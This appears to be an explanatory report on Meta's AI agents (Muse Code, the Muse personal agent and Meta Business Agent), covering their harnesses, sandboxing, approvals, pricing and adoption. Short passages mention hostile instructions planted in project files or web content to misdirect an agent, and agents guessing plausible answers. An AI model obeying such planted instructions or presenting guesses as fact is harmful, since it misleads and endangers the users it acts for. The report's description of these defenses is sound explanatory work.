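Code completion, an older AI programming tool, suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. The programmer still has to find the right file, accept or reject the suggestion, and run the program to see whether it works. A coding agent takes over much of that work. If told that a shop's invoices show the wrong date, for example, it will look for the cause, change the files, run the tests and try again if they fail.

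The software that lets a model do this is called a harness. It gives the model tools, runs the commands the model requests and returns the results. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Willison (2026) quotes Meta as saying it trained Spark 1.2 together with its own harness. The training included selected recordings of earlier runs, practice in using subagents, and "compaction" (shortening a long conversation so work can continue).

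### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop puts the wrong date on orders placed late in the evening. The shop stores all times in a single worldwide standard, but the order page, the invoices and the confirmation emails each use separate code, in three different files, to convert those times to local dates.

Much of what follows about how Muse Code works comes from *Meta Muse Code review* (Kira, 2026), which quotes Meta's documentation at length. Kira builds AI agents at eesel, which sells customer-service agents. The review covers the August beta, so Meta may have changed some details since.

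The developer installs Muse Code with a one-line command in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The first time the developer runs it in the shop's project folder, Muse Code prompts them to choose whether to trust that folder. If they trust it, Muse Code loads any instructions, rules and scripts stored there. Otherwise it does not load them, which is safer with a stranger's code because those files could contain instructions meant to misdirect the agent.

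The developer then describes the bug. The model searches the project for code that handles dates, opens the files it finds and traces how they depend on each other. Each search is a tool call, as in the packing-list example, but here Muse Code supplies the tools.

The model then makes a plan, which might be to write one shared function that converts times to dates, use it in all three files, and add a test for an order placed at 11:30 p.m. The developer's request doesn't specify whether the date should follow the customer's time zone or the shop's. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company trained that version to ask about ambiguous requests, seek help when stuck, and get confirmation before consequential actions.

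Once the shared function exists, three subagents can update the three files at the same time. Muse Code gives each one a "worktree" in Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. A worktree is an extra copy of the project's files that shares the same recorded history. This lets one subagent edit the invoices without disturbing another's half-finished work on the emails.

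Each subagent runs the tests in its own worktree, a separate copy of the code. When a test fails, the model receives the error message and can try a different change. In an example from Meta's documentation, a subagent's fix passed every test in its worktree while the main copy still failed the test for that bug.

The subagents save their finished work on separate branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the main agent reviews or merges these one at a time. The developer can then compare the old and new code line by line before putting the new code into the live shop. This comparison matters even when every test passes, because the agent wrote the new test and may have misunderstood which date the shop wanted.

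### What subagents save and cost

If each of the three edits takes ten minutes, three subagents can finish them in about ten minutes instead of thirty, not counting the time to write the shared function and merge the results. The gain is small for one bug but would be much larger for a change to forty files. The developer's computer limits how many subagents can run at once. When Meta demonstrated a job with six subagents, four ran while two waited.

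Token costs are harder to estimate. If three subagents each read the same 40,000 tokens of code, they read 80,000 more in total than a single agent would. The harness also resends the conversation to the model at every step, so Meta bills much of that text repeatedly, although often at the lower cached rate. But each subagent resends a shorter conversation than one agent doing all three edits would. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the net effect in Muse Code.

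Besides the subagents that edit files, Muse Code has specialized background agents that stay active for the whole session. IT-Online reports that staying active helps them avoid gathering the same information twice.

Worktrees prevent subagents from overwriting each other's files, but their changes can still conflict when the main agent combines them. If two subagents have rewritten the same line, Git stops and someone has to choose a version. A conflict is less obvious when one subagent renames a function while another writes new code that uses the old name. Git may combine the two without reporting a conflict, and the program then fails.

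Some tasks also have to wait for others, so the agents' changes cannot all be merged at the end. In an example from Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation*, the documentation for another system that coordinates coding agents, an agent cannot run a test for a clock display until it can see the display's code. The date bug has the same problem, because the three subagents need the shared function before they start. Course slides on parallel agents from the University of Texas at Austin recommend deciding in advance which files each task may touch.

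### Permissions and logs

A coding agent can do damage because it runs commands on the developer's computer. Another set of UT Austin slides distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. The operating system should enforce the access limits so that they hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Too many approval requests cause "prompt fatigue," in which people start approving requests without reading them.

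Muse Code turns on both kinds of protection from the first run. Its sandbox, a restricted area set up by the operating system, lets the agent write only in the project folder and a temporary folder. Git's records and the agent's own settings are read-only. If Muse Code cannot confirm that the sandbox is working, it does not run the command. The first connection to a new internet address also requires approval.

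Developers can choose how often Muse Code asks for approval, and an automatic "approval judge" reviews some of the requests. They can also turn off the sandbox and approvals together, but Meta warns them never to do so on a computer with access to real passwords or systems. Pressing Escape interrupts the main agent but not its subagents, which need a separate stop command that a developer could easily forget when they see something going wrong.

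Muse Code records every model call, tool call and approval in a log on the developer's machine, and uses the log to rebuild the session after a crash. When it cannot determine whether an interrupted edit went through, it marks the outcome as unknown and instructs the agent to check before retrying. Recovery matters most on long jobs, and one of Meta's case studies involved more than 1,000 tool calls over as long as 24 hours. Verdent, whose guide to Muse Code describes that case, found no independent stress test of the recovery system.

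People can use the log to explain a mistake, but not to prevent it. Muse Code keeps the log locally, so a company that wants to oversee hundreds of developers would also need a way to collect the files.

### Release status and features for teams

Muse Code has probably been in general release since September. By September 22, Meta's developer site had announced that it was "now out of beta," with new plans and features, although a banner on the same site still offered Muse Spark on Muse Code as a "public preview." Amplifying's *Muse Code* (2026), a profile on a site that tracks coding agents, still called it a beta in late November. Meta's announcement is more reliable, but companies should check the terms before signing.

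At launch, Muse Code ran only on macOS and Linux and had no app of its own, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Code AI coding agent for macOS and Linux*. The documentation Kira read in August did not mention Windows, and a lack of Windows support would exclude many corporate developers. Muse Code can run unattended as part of the automatic checks that many teams run on every code change.

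Meta at first charged only by the token and offered an email alert but no spending limit. This worried some early users, since an agent that creates its own subagents can run up a bill quickly. Meta has since added four subscription plans. The lowest, Everyday Usage, allows 10 to 50 prompts every five hours. High Usage allows five times as much, Power Usage 20 times and Maximum Usage 80 times. Only the top two include Wonder Full. Subscribers who reach their limit have to wait or upgrade, so they cannot get a surprise bill unless they also use a separate API key.

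These plans seem to suit individuals better than companies. Amplifying could not establish whether Muse Code supports single sign-on, which lets employees use their company login and lets the company cut off access when they leave. It also found no published list of compliance certifications. In August, some developers complained that signing up took them through Facebook, which many corporate firewalls block. They could log in by email instead, but two people reported that Meta asked them for a verification selfie.

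### Coding tests and independent trials

Spark 1.3 was a large improvement on the model Muse Code had launched with four weeks earlier. Meta published these coding scores:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1, long programming tasks | 55.0 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE Atlas, understanding a codebase | 46.2 | 59.4 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
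| Terminal-Bench 2.1, work in a terminal | 82.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

Spark 1.3's lead on DeepSWE is too small to be a good reason for choosing it, and on Terminal-Bench it only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead on SWE Atlas is larger. Wonder Full gave Meta a wider lead on DeepSWE in October.

It is difficult to tell how much of such a score comes from the model and how much from the harness. Kira noticed that two of Meta's launch charts compared Spark 1.2 in Muse Code with Spark 1.1 in a generic harness. Spark 1.2 scored about 6.7 points higher on one and 6.3 on the other. On Meta's internal coding test, for which no harness was named in the chart, the gain was only 2.3 points, from 68.3 to 70.6.

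The charts mixed two changes, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Kira's conclusion that about two-thirds of the improvement came from the harness goes too far, because points on different tests are not equivalent and the internal test may be harder to improve on. A company that already has a harness should therefore test the model in it before relying on Meta's scores.

Customers can also run Muse Spark inside Claude Code or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and Meta's developer guide explains how. Meta says it trained Spark 1.2 on several harnesses, although the model works best in Muse Code. One user reported that an older Spark model got stuck searching files in OpenCode and could not finish a simple task.

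Meta also had Spark 1.2 write kernels, the small programs that do a model's basic arithmetic on graphics chips. In one task, it had to write code for part of a language model without importing the library that contained the existing version. DataNorth notes that Meta presented this as a demonstration of ability, not a benchmark. Kernels are difficult to write, but writing them is different from fixing a company's ordinary bugs.

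No one appears to have published a controlled trial comparing Muse Code with Claude Code or Codex on real projects. Kira found none in about 220 comments on a launch discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter called Muse Code "rough around the edges" but "actually pretty good" when combined with the almost free contributor tier.

Public signs of use are also scarce. By October 12, Amplifying had counted 568 commits (saved code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub that credited Muse Code, but it found only three in the week ending November 22. One project accounted for 83 of the 100 commits it sampled. The count excludes private projects, where most companies keep their code, and work that does not credit the agent. It cannot measure total use, but it does not support Meta's description of "broad adoption" in September.

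Meta does not appear to have published figures on how much its own engineers use Muse Code. Someone asked about this in the launch discussion, but nobody with inside knowledge replied. Meta has thousands of programmers, so a comparison of their work with and without the agent would be more useful to a corporate buyer than another benchmark.

### Comparison with Claude Code and Codex

The three agents do much the same basic work. The table combines current product documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI with Kira's August comparison of prices:

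| | Muse Code | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where developers use it | Terminal | Terminal, code editors, desktop app, browser | Terminal, code editors, app |
| Main controls | Sandbox and approvals, both on by default | Permission rules, plus a sandbox for commands | Adjustable sandbox and approval settings |
| Individual monthly plans | Four plans, prices shown at sign-up | $20, $100 or $200 in August | $8, $20 or from $100 in August |
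| Limit on metered spending in August | Email alert only | Adjustable monthly limit | Limit for the whole organization |

Claude Code and Codex are available in more places. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* also cover a kit for building other agents on the same foundation. Developers can change permissions from a menu in the Codex app and can save their own defaults, including which folders the agent may write to. These are practical advantages for a company whose developers do not all work in a terminal.

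In August, Kira considered Muse Code the only one of six agents that automatically gave each subagent its own worktree. Claude Code can also create worktrees and, according to Anthropic's documentation, asks before deleting one whose changes it cannot check. Muse Code's advantage is therefore mostly convenience, and competitors could copy it fairly easily.

### Whether Muse Code saves money

Alexandr Wang has promoted Muse Code partly on price. When Spark 1.3 came out, he told Axios that it was "very competitive with frontier models." Muse Code should be a bargain if customers can get nearly the best results at a much lower token price.

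Suppose fixing the date bug takes 2 million input tokens, most of them from resending the conversation, and 40,000 output tokens. Without cache discounts, Spark 1.3 would cost 2 × $1.25 + 0.04 × $4.25 = $2.67. A model priced like Muse Wonder or Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $8.80. Spark would be cheaper unless it needed more than 3.3 times as many tokens.

Spark's price advantage is much smaller against a cheaper competitor, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Willison used for comparison. Flash cost $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output in August. The same repair would cost $3.30 with Flash, so Spark would lose its advantage if it used about 24% more tokens.

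The available evidence suggests that Spark does not use enough extra tokens to cancel out its lower price. In August, Artificial Analysis put the cost of Spark 1.2 at about 40 cents a task on its general index, and no model that scored higher cost less. Spark 1.3 then used about a quarter fewer tokens in Meta's tests. But neither result compares Muse Code with Claude Code or Codex on the same completed coding job.

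The cost of a developer's time can outweigh the savings on tokens. At $100 an hour, the $6.13 that Spark saves over the more expensive model pays for less than four minutes of work. If a developer has to spend five more minutes correcting Spark's fix, the company loses money. Wang's argument therefore depends heavily on whether Spark performs as well on a company's own code as on Meta's tests.

It is weaker for Wonder, which costs about as much per token as its main rivals. It is hard to check for subscriptions, because Meta shows prices only during sign-up and they can vary by region. Subscribers start in contributor mode, which lets Meta train on their code until they turn it off. A company should turn it off before its developers open a private project.

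## The Muse agent at work

The Muse agent is for anyone aged 18 or over who can send a text message, whereas Muse Code is useful only to people who program. The user types a request in Meta's app or WhatsApp and can close the app while the agent works.

### How the agent carries out a task

Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software on a shared server in Meta's cloud. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes it as a Linux computer with a browser and enough memory and storage for tasks such as running programs the agent has written. The model runs elsewhere. At each step, the virtual machine sends the model the information it needs, and the model returns the next action, much as in the packing-list example.

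The agent can reach other services through a connector or a browser. A connector links it to an email account or calendar through that service's API, and comes with written instructions on how to use the service well. If no connector exists, the agent can write one or open the browser and click through the website as a person would. It can also split a job among subagents and repeat a task on a schedule.

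A separate program called Sentinel checks every action that leaves the virtual machine and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, users can give the agent read-only access to a service and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. The agent asks before sending an email or buying something, but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized. Meta's executives chose this balance partly to avoid prompt fatigue, which is also a risk with coding agents.

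When the agent finishes or needs a decision, it sends the user a message. The user can also open a full record of what the agent has done and plans to do.

### Reordering stock for a bicycle shop

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks the agent to check the stock list and reorder any inner tubes with fewer than ten left, from the usual supplier, for no more than $400. The stock list is in Google Sheets, the old invoices are in the owner's email, and the supplier sells through a website.

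The agent reads the sheet, finds three sizes with fewer than ten tubes left, and searches the email for the last invoice to see where the shop bought them. This part should go well. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a test in which the agent added a row to a live Google Sheet in nine seconds. The most likely mistake is that nobody at the shop has recorded Saturday's sales, in which case the agent will order too few tubes.

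Next, the agent opens the supplier's website and logs in with a stored password, which it can use without seeing. More can go wrong at this step. The site may have changed its layout, or it may list two inner tubes with nearly the same name. The supplier may also not want agents on its site. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. A supplier with that policy could close the shop's account.

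The agent fills the cart and stops, and the owner gets a request to approve, say, $312 of tubes. The owner can see at a glance that the total is under $400, but may well miss a wrong part number while serving a customer.

The agent can pay with Link, a checkout service from Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number, so the shop's real card details stay hidden. This suits ordinary online stores better than wholesalers, many of which send an invoice due in 30 days. The agent could perhaps still place the order on account if the website allows it, but Link's purchase protection would presumably not apply.

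Finally, the agent records the expected delivery in the sheet, asks permission to email the receipt to the shop's bookkeeper, and reports back. The owner could have it repeat the job every Monday, which would save far more time than a single order. But if the agent has picked the wrong size, the shop will keep receiving it until someone notices. Booking a business trip would involve much the same steps, but it is harder to get money back for a nonrefundable ticket than for a box of tubes.

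Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, admits that the agent "can and will still make mistakes." Employees had used it since early 2026, and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned." Meta tries to limit the damage from errors and from hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads, but those limits do little when the owner has approved an order for the wrong tubes.

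### How many people use it

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent by the October 21 earnings call. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by Veiga, said about a quarter of them used it "on any given day," which is roughly 2.5 million people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, writes instead that a quarter of users use it daily. That is a stronger claim, since the 2.5 million may be partly different people each day.

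Shopping was the leading use. More than a quarter of users gave the agent shopping-related tasks, according to 东方财富网, and the average order, including travel, was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than either company had expected. Personal productivity came next, along with connecting the agent to email and calendars. Zuckerberg said the agent was retaining users at more than twice the rate that Threads did in its early days.

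These are impressive numbers for a six-week-old product, but they mainly measure consumer use and give very little evidence of demand from companies. Meta did not separately count people who use the agent at work, so a shop owner ordering stock from a personal account is counted the same way as someone buying shoes. Some of the email and calendar use is surely for work, but an employee trying a free app does not show that an employer would sign a contract for it.

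Meta has also started taking the agent beyond North America. By November 12, it was promoting the agent for product research and price comparison in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026).

### Human callers

In August, Meta employees began testing a feature that let the Muse agent make phone calls, and Meta gradually offered it to users after the launch. The agent could call an American business to book an appointment, check whether an item was in stock or get a quote, and then send the user a transcript and a summary.

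In mid-September, Meta told employees that human contractors would now make some of these calls. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters that Meta had turned this on for half of its staff, who could opt out. One reason was that people kept hanging up on the AI. An employee who had the agent call his insurance company found that it could not get past the greeting. A Meta vice president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She said the AI's rate was lower but did not say by how much.

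Many employees disliked the idea. One wrote that a tester had learned only afterward that a person had made the call, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. Another had asked the agent to negotiate his cable bill and found in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. The vice president apologized, called the lack of disclosure "a miss" and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson said that employees had mostly responded very well, and that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and had proper disclosures.

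Meta tested an earlier assistant, called M, in Messenger about a decade ago. Press reports later estimated that people had done around 70% of its work.

Human callers would change what the agent costs to run. Suppose a call takes ten minutes, including time on hold, and a contractor costs Meta $15 an hour. Each call would cost $2.50, so eight calls would use up a $20 monthly subscription. Meta expects to make the agent's computing more than ten times as efficient within a year, but it cannot expect a similar gain from a call center.

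*Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reported on November 12 that paying subscribers could have the agent schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold. Limiting calls to subscribers makes sense if the calls are expensive.

Confidentiality is the bigger problem for a company. A request to call a supplier may include the company's current price and the most it would accept, and a request to call a client may include details the company has promised not to share. The virtual machine keeps this information from other users' agents, but not from the call-center contractor who reads the request. Meta assured its employees that the contractors had received a lot of training in data safety, and one employee replied that training was not a security mechanism. Before letting staff use the agent for calls, a company should get Meta to put in writing who can make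 the calls, listen to them and read the transcripts.

### What a company needs

An employer might be responsible for hundreds of agents, each with access to a different employee's email. The table compares what Meta gives individual users with what it has documented for employers.

| What a company needs | What one user gets | What Meta has documented for employers |
|---|---|---|
| Central accounts | A personal account | Nothing |
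| Permission limits | Separate read and write access, with limits by task, purchase or time | No way to set limits for all staff |
| Records of actions | A full history of finished and planned actions | No export to the company's security software |
| Links to business software | Connectors for common services, and the agent can write others | No connectors that the employer manages |
| Responsibility for mistakes | Purchase protection on eligible orders | No terms for the agent's own errors |

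The right-hand column comes mostly from Columbus, who looked for these features in Meta's launch documents and in the product in September. Meta did not respond to his questions and does not appear to have published anything since that would change the entries. It has announced paid subscriptions for workplaces and a Confidential VM, which would keep even Meta from reading a user's data, but neither announcement covers the items in the table.

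Any employee can already install the agent without waiting for a company edition, connect it to their work email and let it act with whatever access they have. If the employee leaves, the employer can close the email account but has no documented way to inspect the agent or find out what information it has kept.

The employer may not know that an employee is using the agent. Many security teams watch for OAuth grants, the records a service creates when a user gives another program access to an account without sharing the password. If the employee gives the agent an API key instead, the service creates no such record, and the team would have to check who has created keys and what each service's logs show.

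Administrators can control which parts of their company's network the agent can reach through its built-in support for Tailscale, which makes software for private networks. This protects the company's machines, but not the outside services that employees use in a browser.

The agent is most advanced at building business software. In Columbus' main test, a 79-word request produced a working app for tracking sales deals, and six more requests added features such as data import and a briefing. The app correctly totaled four deals at $140,000 and rejected an entry that was not a valid number. An app like this would be useful to a small sales team. But the test used a personal account with no company systems attached, so it could not show whether a large employer's security controls would detect or stop the agent.

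Responsibility for the agent's mistakes is the least settled issue. Link's protection covers lost or damaged goods, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, so the bicycle shop might be able to send the wrong tubes back for free. It would not compensate the shop for a week without the right ones, or for a confidential price list the agent had emailed to the wrong customer. Since the agent asks before it sends or buys anything, Meta could also argue that the person who tapped "approve" made the decision. A large company would want the contract to specify who is responsible.

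### Paid plans for businesses

Meta launched the agent with a free tier and two paid plans, at $20 and $100 a month. The free tier included 100 million tokens a week, according to Social Media Today. A developer would pay $125 for that many Muse Spark 1.3 input tokens through the Muse API, or $15 if Meta billed them all at the cached rate. Meta made the allowance generous to attract users, though few can come near the limit.

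The subscriptions Zuckerberg plans for business owners and for workplaces have no price or date yet, and they would have to meet rather different needs. The bicycle shop's owner could probably manage with a personal plan with a higher limit, especially as the agent can already connect to a Meta advertising account and suggest how to promote a sale.

A company whose staff need the agent at work would need more than a higher limit. A firm with 200 employees could buy each of them a $20 plan today for $4,000 a month, but each employee would then have a personal account and decide separately what their agent may read. A workplace plan would be worth more than these personal plans only if it included the controls missing from the table.

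### Agents that deal with other agents

Many of the problems that could arise with the inner tubes come from having an agent use a website made for people. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects agents to eventually stop using such websites and deal with businesses more directly. In October, Meta and seven other companies were developing an open standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, among the other companies, along with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart.

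At present, a company can either block an agent or let it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could. The Personal Agent Protocol website uses a hotel to illustrate more limited access. Any agent could search for rooms. After the guest signed in on the hotel's own page, the agent could also see existing reservations and, with the guest's approval, book a room. The guest would choose whether the agent could view the account, make changes, or both.

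The bicycle shop's supplier could set up something similar. It might let any agent browse the catalog, show the shop's trade prices to a signed-in agent, and require the owner's approval for an order. The shop's agent would get exact product codes from the supplier's API or agent, so it would be less likely to pick the wrong tube. The shop would still have to keep its stock list up to date.

All this depends on businesses joining, and Li told analysts that adoption "will likely be uneven." Osmonbekov explains that sellers might hesitate because customers who leave the browsing to the Muse agent give Meta influence over which shops they find and where they spend their money. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes how large retailers are already making their own arrangements. Although Walmart is helping to develop the protocol, it announced its own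 gateway and terms of service for shopping agents in October, according to MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026).

The protocol may reassure some of them because it lets customers use any company's personal agent and businesses answer with any agent. A shopper could send an agent from one of Meta's competitors to a store that uses Sierra's, and Meta would have no part in the sale. This openness makes the standard easier for a retailer to accept, but it weakens the advantage Meta hopes to get from supplying the agents on both sides.

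## Meta Business Agent

Meta Business Agent replies to customers on a business's behalf in Meta's messaging apps, while the Muse agent shops for the customer. Small businesses can turn it on in the WhatsApp Business app, a free phone app for shops and tradespeople. Larger businesses can use the Meta Business Agent Platform, which connects the agent to their own software. The two versions differ in what the agent can do and how Meta charges for it.

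### Setting up the agent

A shop owner who takes orders over WhatsApp can set up Meta Business Agent by selecting it in the app's Tools menu and confirming the account. The agent then learns from the shop's past chats, Facebook page and website, according to Meta's *Grow your business with an AI agent that responds like you*. The owner can also add a catalog, a price list or other documents.

The owner can also set the agent's tone, its active hours and the topics it should leave to a person. The agent can answer everyone, only new customers, or only people who arrive from an ad. Before it goes live, the owner can chat with it as a customer would and rewrite any bad replies.

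Past chats are probably the most useful material, because they contain answers nobody has written down elsewhere, such as which brands run small. They are also the riskiest. If the owner once gave a regular customer 20% off, the agent might offer a stranger the same discount, so an explicit rule about discounts would be wise.

A chain of 50 shoe shops would more likely use the platform. The chain's developers would supply similar material, write "skills" (instructions on tone and priorities) and connect the agent to the systems that track stock and orders. Meta says the platform works with hundreds of systems, including Shopify for online stores and Zendesk for customer support.

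In July, Meta excluded businesses in finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimonial services from the platform. Banks and hospitals answer many routine questions, so the exclusions rule out some of the large companies that a seller of business software would most want as customers.

### One conversation on WhatsApp

At nine in the evening, a customer asks the São Paulo shop whether it has a certain blue running shoe in size 38. Her message opens a 24-hour "customer service window" in which the shop can reply freely. Each new message from her restarts the 24 hours. Once the window closes, the shop can send her only templates, which are standard messages for purposes such as order updates and promotions.

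The agent finds the shoe in the catalog and replies with the price and available sizes. When the customer adds that she runs on muddy trails, it suggests another model with a deeper tread. Meta advises owners to choose popular products for the agent to recommend, so a suggestion may reflect what the shop wants to sell as well as what the customer needs.

She decides to buy the second pair. In the app version, the agent can collect her size, name and address, and the owner would probably finish the sale. Meta says the agent can close sales, but its guide for small businesses also describes handing the chat to a person to complete the purchase. The platform version can do more because it has access to the company's systems. It could look up an order for a chain or book an appointment for a hairdresser.

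The next morning, the customer asks about returning shoes she bought last month. The owner has set the agent to hand off questions about returns, so it sends an alert and the owner takes over the chat. The agent learns from the owner's replies, which should help it answer similar questions later but could also lead it to repeat a one-time exception.

On the platform, an employee normally takes over by sending a message, which stops the agent from replying. According to Zernio's *Change who answers a conversation (handover)*, a guide for developers who connect software to messaging apps, only the business set up as the phone number's "escalation partner" can stop the agent before sending a message. Otherwise, the agent could reply again while an employee is still reading the thread.

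360dialog, a company that connects businesses to WhatsApp, warns that one of the commands available for returning a chat to the agent leaves the conversation idle instead of passing it straight back.

### When the shop's information is wrong or missing

If the price of a trail shoe rose from $60 to $70 last week and nobody updated the catalog, the agent will probably quote $60 to everyone who asks. An employee might learn of the same mistake from the first complaint, but the agent depends on someone correcting the catalog. The catalog may also list size 38 after the shop has sold the last pair in that size. A live connection to the stock system would help, as long as that system is accurate.

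The agent's behavior is harder to predict when it has no information. A customer might ask whether the shoe suits someone with a knee injury, which neither the catalog nor the past chats cover. The agent should reply that it has no answer and bring in the owner. But language models sometimes give a plausible guess instead, and Meta does not appear to have published figures on how often this one does. The owner can tell it to avoid medical questions, but has to think of them first. Reading the first few dozen conversations would probably reveal several more topics to exclude.

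Meta automatically reviews each skill, which can set a rule for the agent, and never applies one that fails. According to 360dialog, the developer still gets confirmation that the skill was created successfully, so a company could believe it had forbidden the agent to promise delivery dates when it had not. Developers have to check each skill's status separately to see whether it passed.

### How many businesses use it

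Meta began testing the agent in India, Mexico and Brazil in October 2024 under the name Business AI, according to Neowin's *Meta rolls out Meta Business Agent globally on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger*. In June 2026, Meta opened it to businesses worldwide and added support for Instagram; it already worked on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta formally launched the agent in India on July 8, along with a way to find businesses inside WhatsApp, according to India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026).

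Availability is still limited, despite the term "worldwide". Meta offers the WhatsApp app version to "eligible businesses in select markets" and promises to add more markets soon. On the platform, eligibility depends on the country where the business is based, and developers have to check each phone number.

At the June launch, Meta said more than 1 million businesses were using the agent on WhatsApp and Messenger. In July, it said more than 1 million were using it each week, and it does not appear to have published a newer figure. The figure includes businesses whether or not they pay, and is about 0.5% of the 200 million companies that The Decoder reported were using Meta's apps each month.

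The agent was handling 10 million conversations a week by launch, up from 1 million in January, according to *Meta's AI Business Agent is free*, a TechHelp.ca blog post for small businesses. That averages only about ten a week per business. People and businesses had more than 1 billion active threads on Meta's apps every day, so the agent took part in a very small share of them.

All these figures date from before August 1, when Meta started charging for the agent on the platform. They show that many businesses were willing to try the agent while it was free. A count from after that date would be a much better measure of demand.

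### What Meta charges

On the platform, the agent costs $2 per million tokens in every country, including message delivery. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* estimates that a typical reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, which costs 4 to 5 cents. Even short replies use this many tokens, presumably because the model has to process its instructions, the shop's material and the conversation before it replies.

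WhatsApp charges businesses separately for other messages, including marketing messages, order updates and login codes, at rates that vary by message type and country. Since October 1, Meta has also charged for "service messages," which are replies written by a person or by another company's AI and had been free since November 2024. Each business phone number still gets 1,000 free service messages a month, and customers do not pay Meta for the messages they send.

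Suppose the São Paulo shop uses the platform and has 500 conversations a month. The agent sends four messages in each, a person sends three more in 100 of them, and the shop sends 200 order confirmations. With no marketing messages, the monthly bill would be:

| Type of message | Number | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's replies | 2,000 | 4 to 5 cents | $80 to $100 |
| Person's replies | 300 | Within the free 1,000 | $0 |
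| Order confirmations | 200 | 0.68 cents | $1.36 |
| Total | 2,500 | | $81.36 to $101.36 |

If people wrote all 2,300 replies, the shop would pay for 1,300 service messages at 0.68 cents each. With the order confirmations, the bill would be $10.20. The agent therefore adds $71 to $91 a month. If a person needs a minute to write each message, the agent saves about 33 hours, at a cost of $2 to $3 an hour. Few shops could hire anyone at that rate, but the agent saves less time if the owner has to check or correct many of the replies.

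The agent looks like less of a bargain compared with other companies' AI. Meta estimates that a complex agent from another company costs about 9 cents a message and a simple one about 2 cents, plus delivery. The shop's bill would be about $190 with the complex agent or $50 with the simple one. On its main price page, Meta compares its agent only with complex ones. A simple agent is also worth considering for a shop whose customers mostly ask about sizes and opening hours.

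Meta's own API could be cheaper still. The 2,000 replies would use up to 50 million tokens, probably nearly all input, and would cost about $5 with Muse Ember, compared with $100 through Meta Business Agent. Delivery and order confirmations would add about $10. But the shop would need a developer to build and maintain its agent, and Ember might not answer as well. A large retailer with its own engineers has a better reason to consider this than a shop with three employees.

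Advertising also affects the cost. If a customer opens a WhatsApp chat from an ad and the shop responds within 24 hours with an ordinary message, most of the shop's messages are free for up to seven days, but Meta still charges for the agent's replies. A busy shop that depends on these ads might prefer to have a person answer during the day and use the agent only at night.

A business also needs a payment method on file. Without one, Meta delivers the agent's replies only to testers the business has chosen. Meta began accepting credit and debit cards for this on September 8. Before that, a business needed a credit line with Meta, which shut out many small companies.

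Most small shops would use the app instead, where the bill is harder to predict. The app version comes with a free allowance, after which the business needs a Meta One subscription, according to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users*. *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta One plans cost between $2.99 and $499 a month.

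The four business plans start at $14.99, $49.99, $149 and $499, according to *メタ、新サブスク「Meta One」開始 Instagram・WhatsApp横断でAI機能を拡張* (2026), a press release republished by the Japanese news site J-CAST ニュース. They also include features unrelated to the agent, such as a verified badge and cloud storage. Meta describes the agent allowances only as "more," "even more," "expanded" and "maximum" access, so a shop would have to subscribe to find out how many replies it gets. At the platform's rates, $14.99 would buy 300 to 375 replies, enough for fewer than 100 of the shoe shop's conversations, though the plan may include more.

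### Effects on sales and response times

Meta does not appear to have published measurements of the agent's effect on sales or response times, and there seems to be no independent study of these effects. Meta instead offers testimonials from business owners. The owner of a guitar business in Mexico says the agent saves time on repetitive questions, and the owner of a Brazilian lingerie shop says it was critical in rebuilding the business. Neither owner gives a figure, and Meta chose which owners to quote.

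Customers who write at night almost certainly get faster replies now, since a shop without night staff would otherwise answer in the morning. It is less clear that sales have improved, because an immediate answer may lead a customer to buy before looking elsewhere, but a wrong one may make the customer leave.

If the shoe shop makes $15 on each pair, five to seven extra sales a month, or little more than one for every 100 conversations, would cover the cost of the agent. But the owner would struggle to detect a gain that small, because a shop that sells about 200 pairs a month could easily sell seven more or fewer by chance.

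Meta could measure the effect much more reliably by turning the agent on for a random half of the customers of several thousand willing shops and comparing their orders, complaints and repeat purchases with those of the other half. Until someone does this, comparing the agent's price with the cost of an employee's time makes a better case for it than any promise of higher sales.

### Meta's control of the channel

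Meta owns the app where the conversation happens and sells the ads that bring customers into it. It also sets the price of delivering a message and sells an agent that can write the reply.

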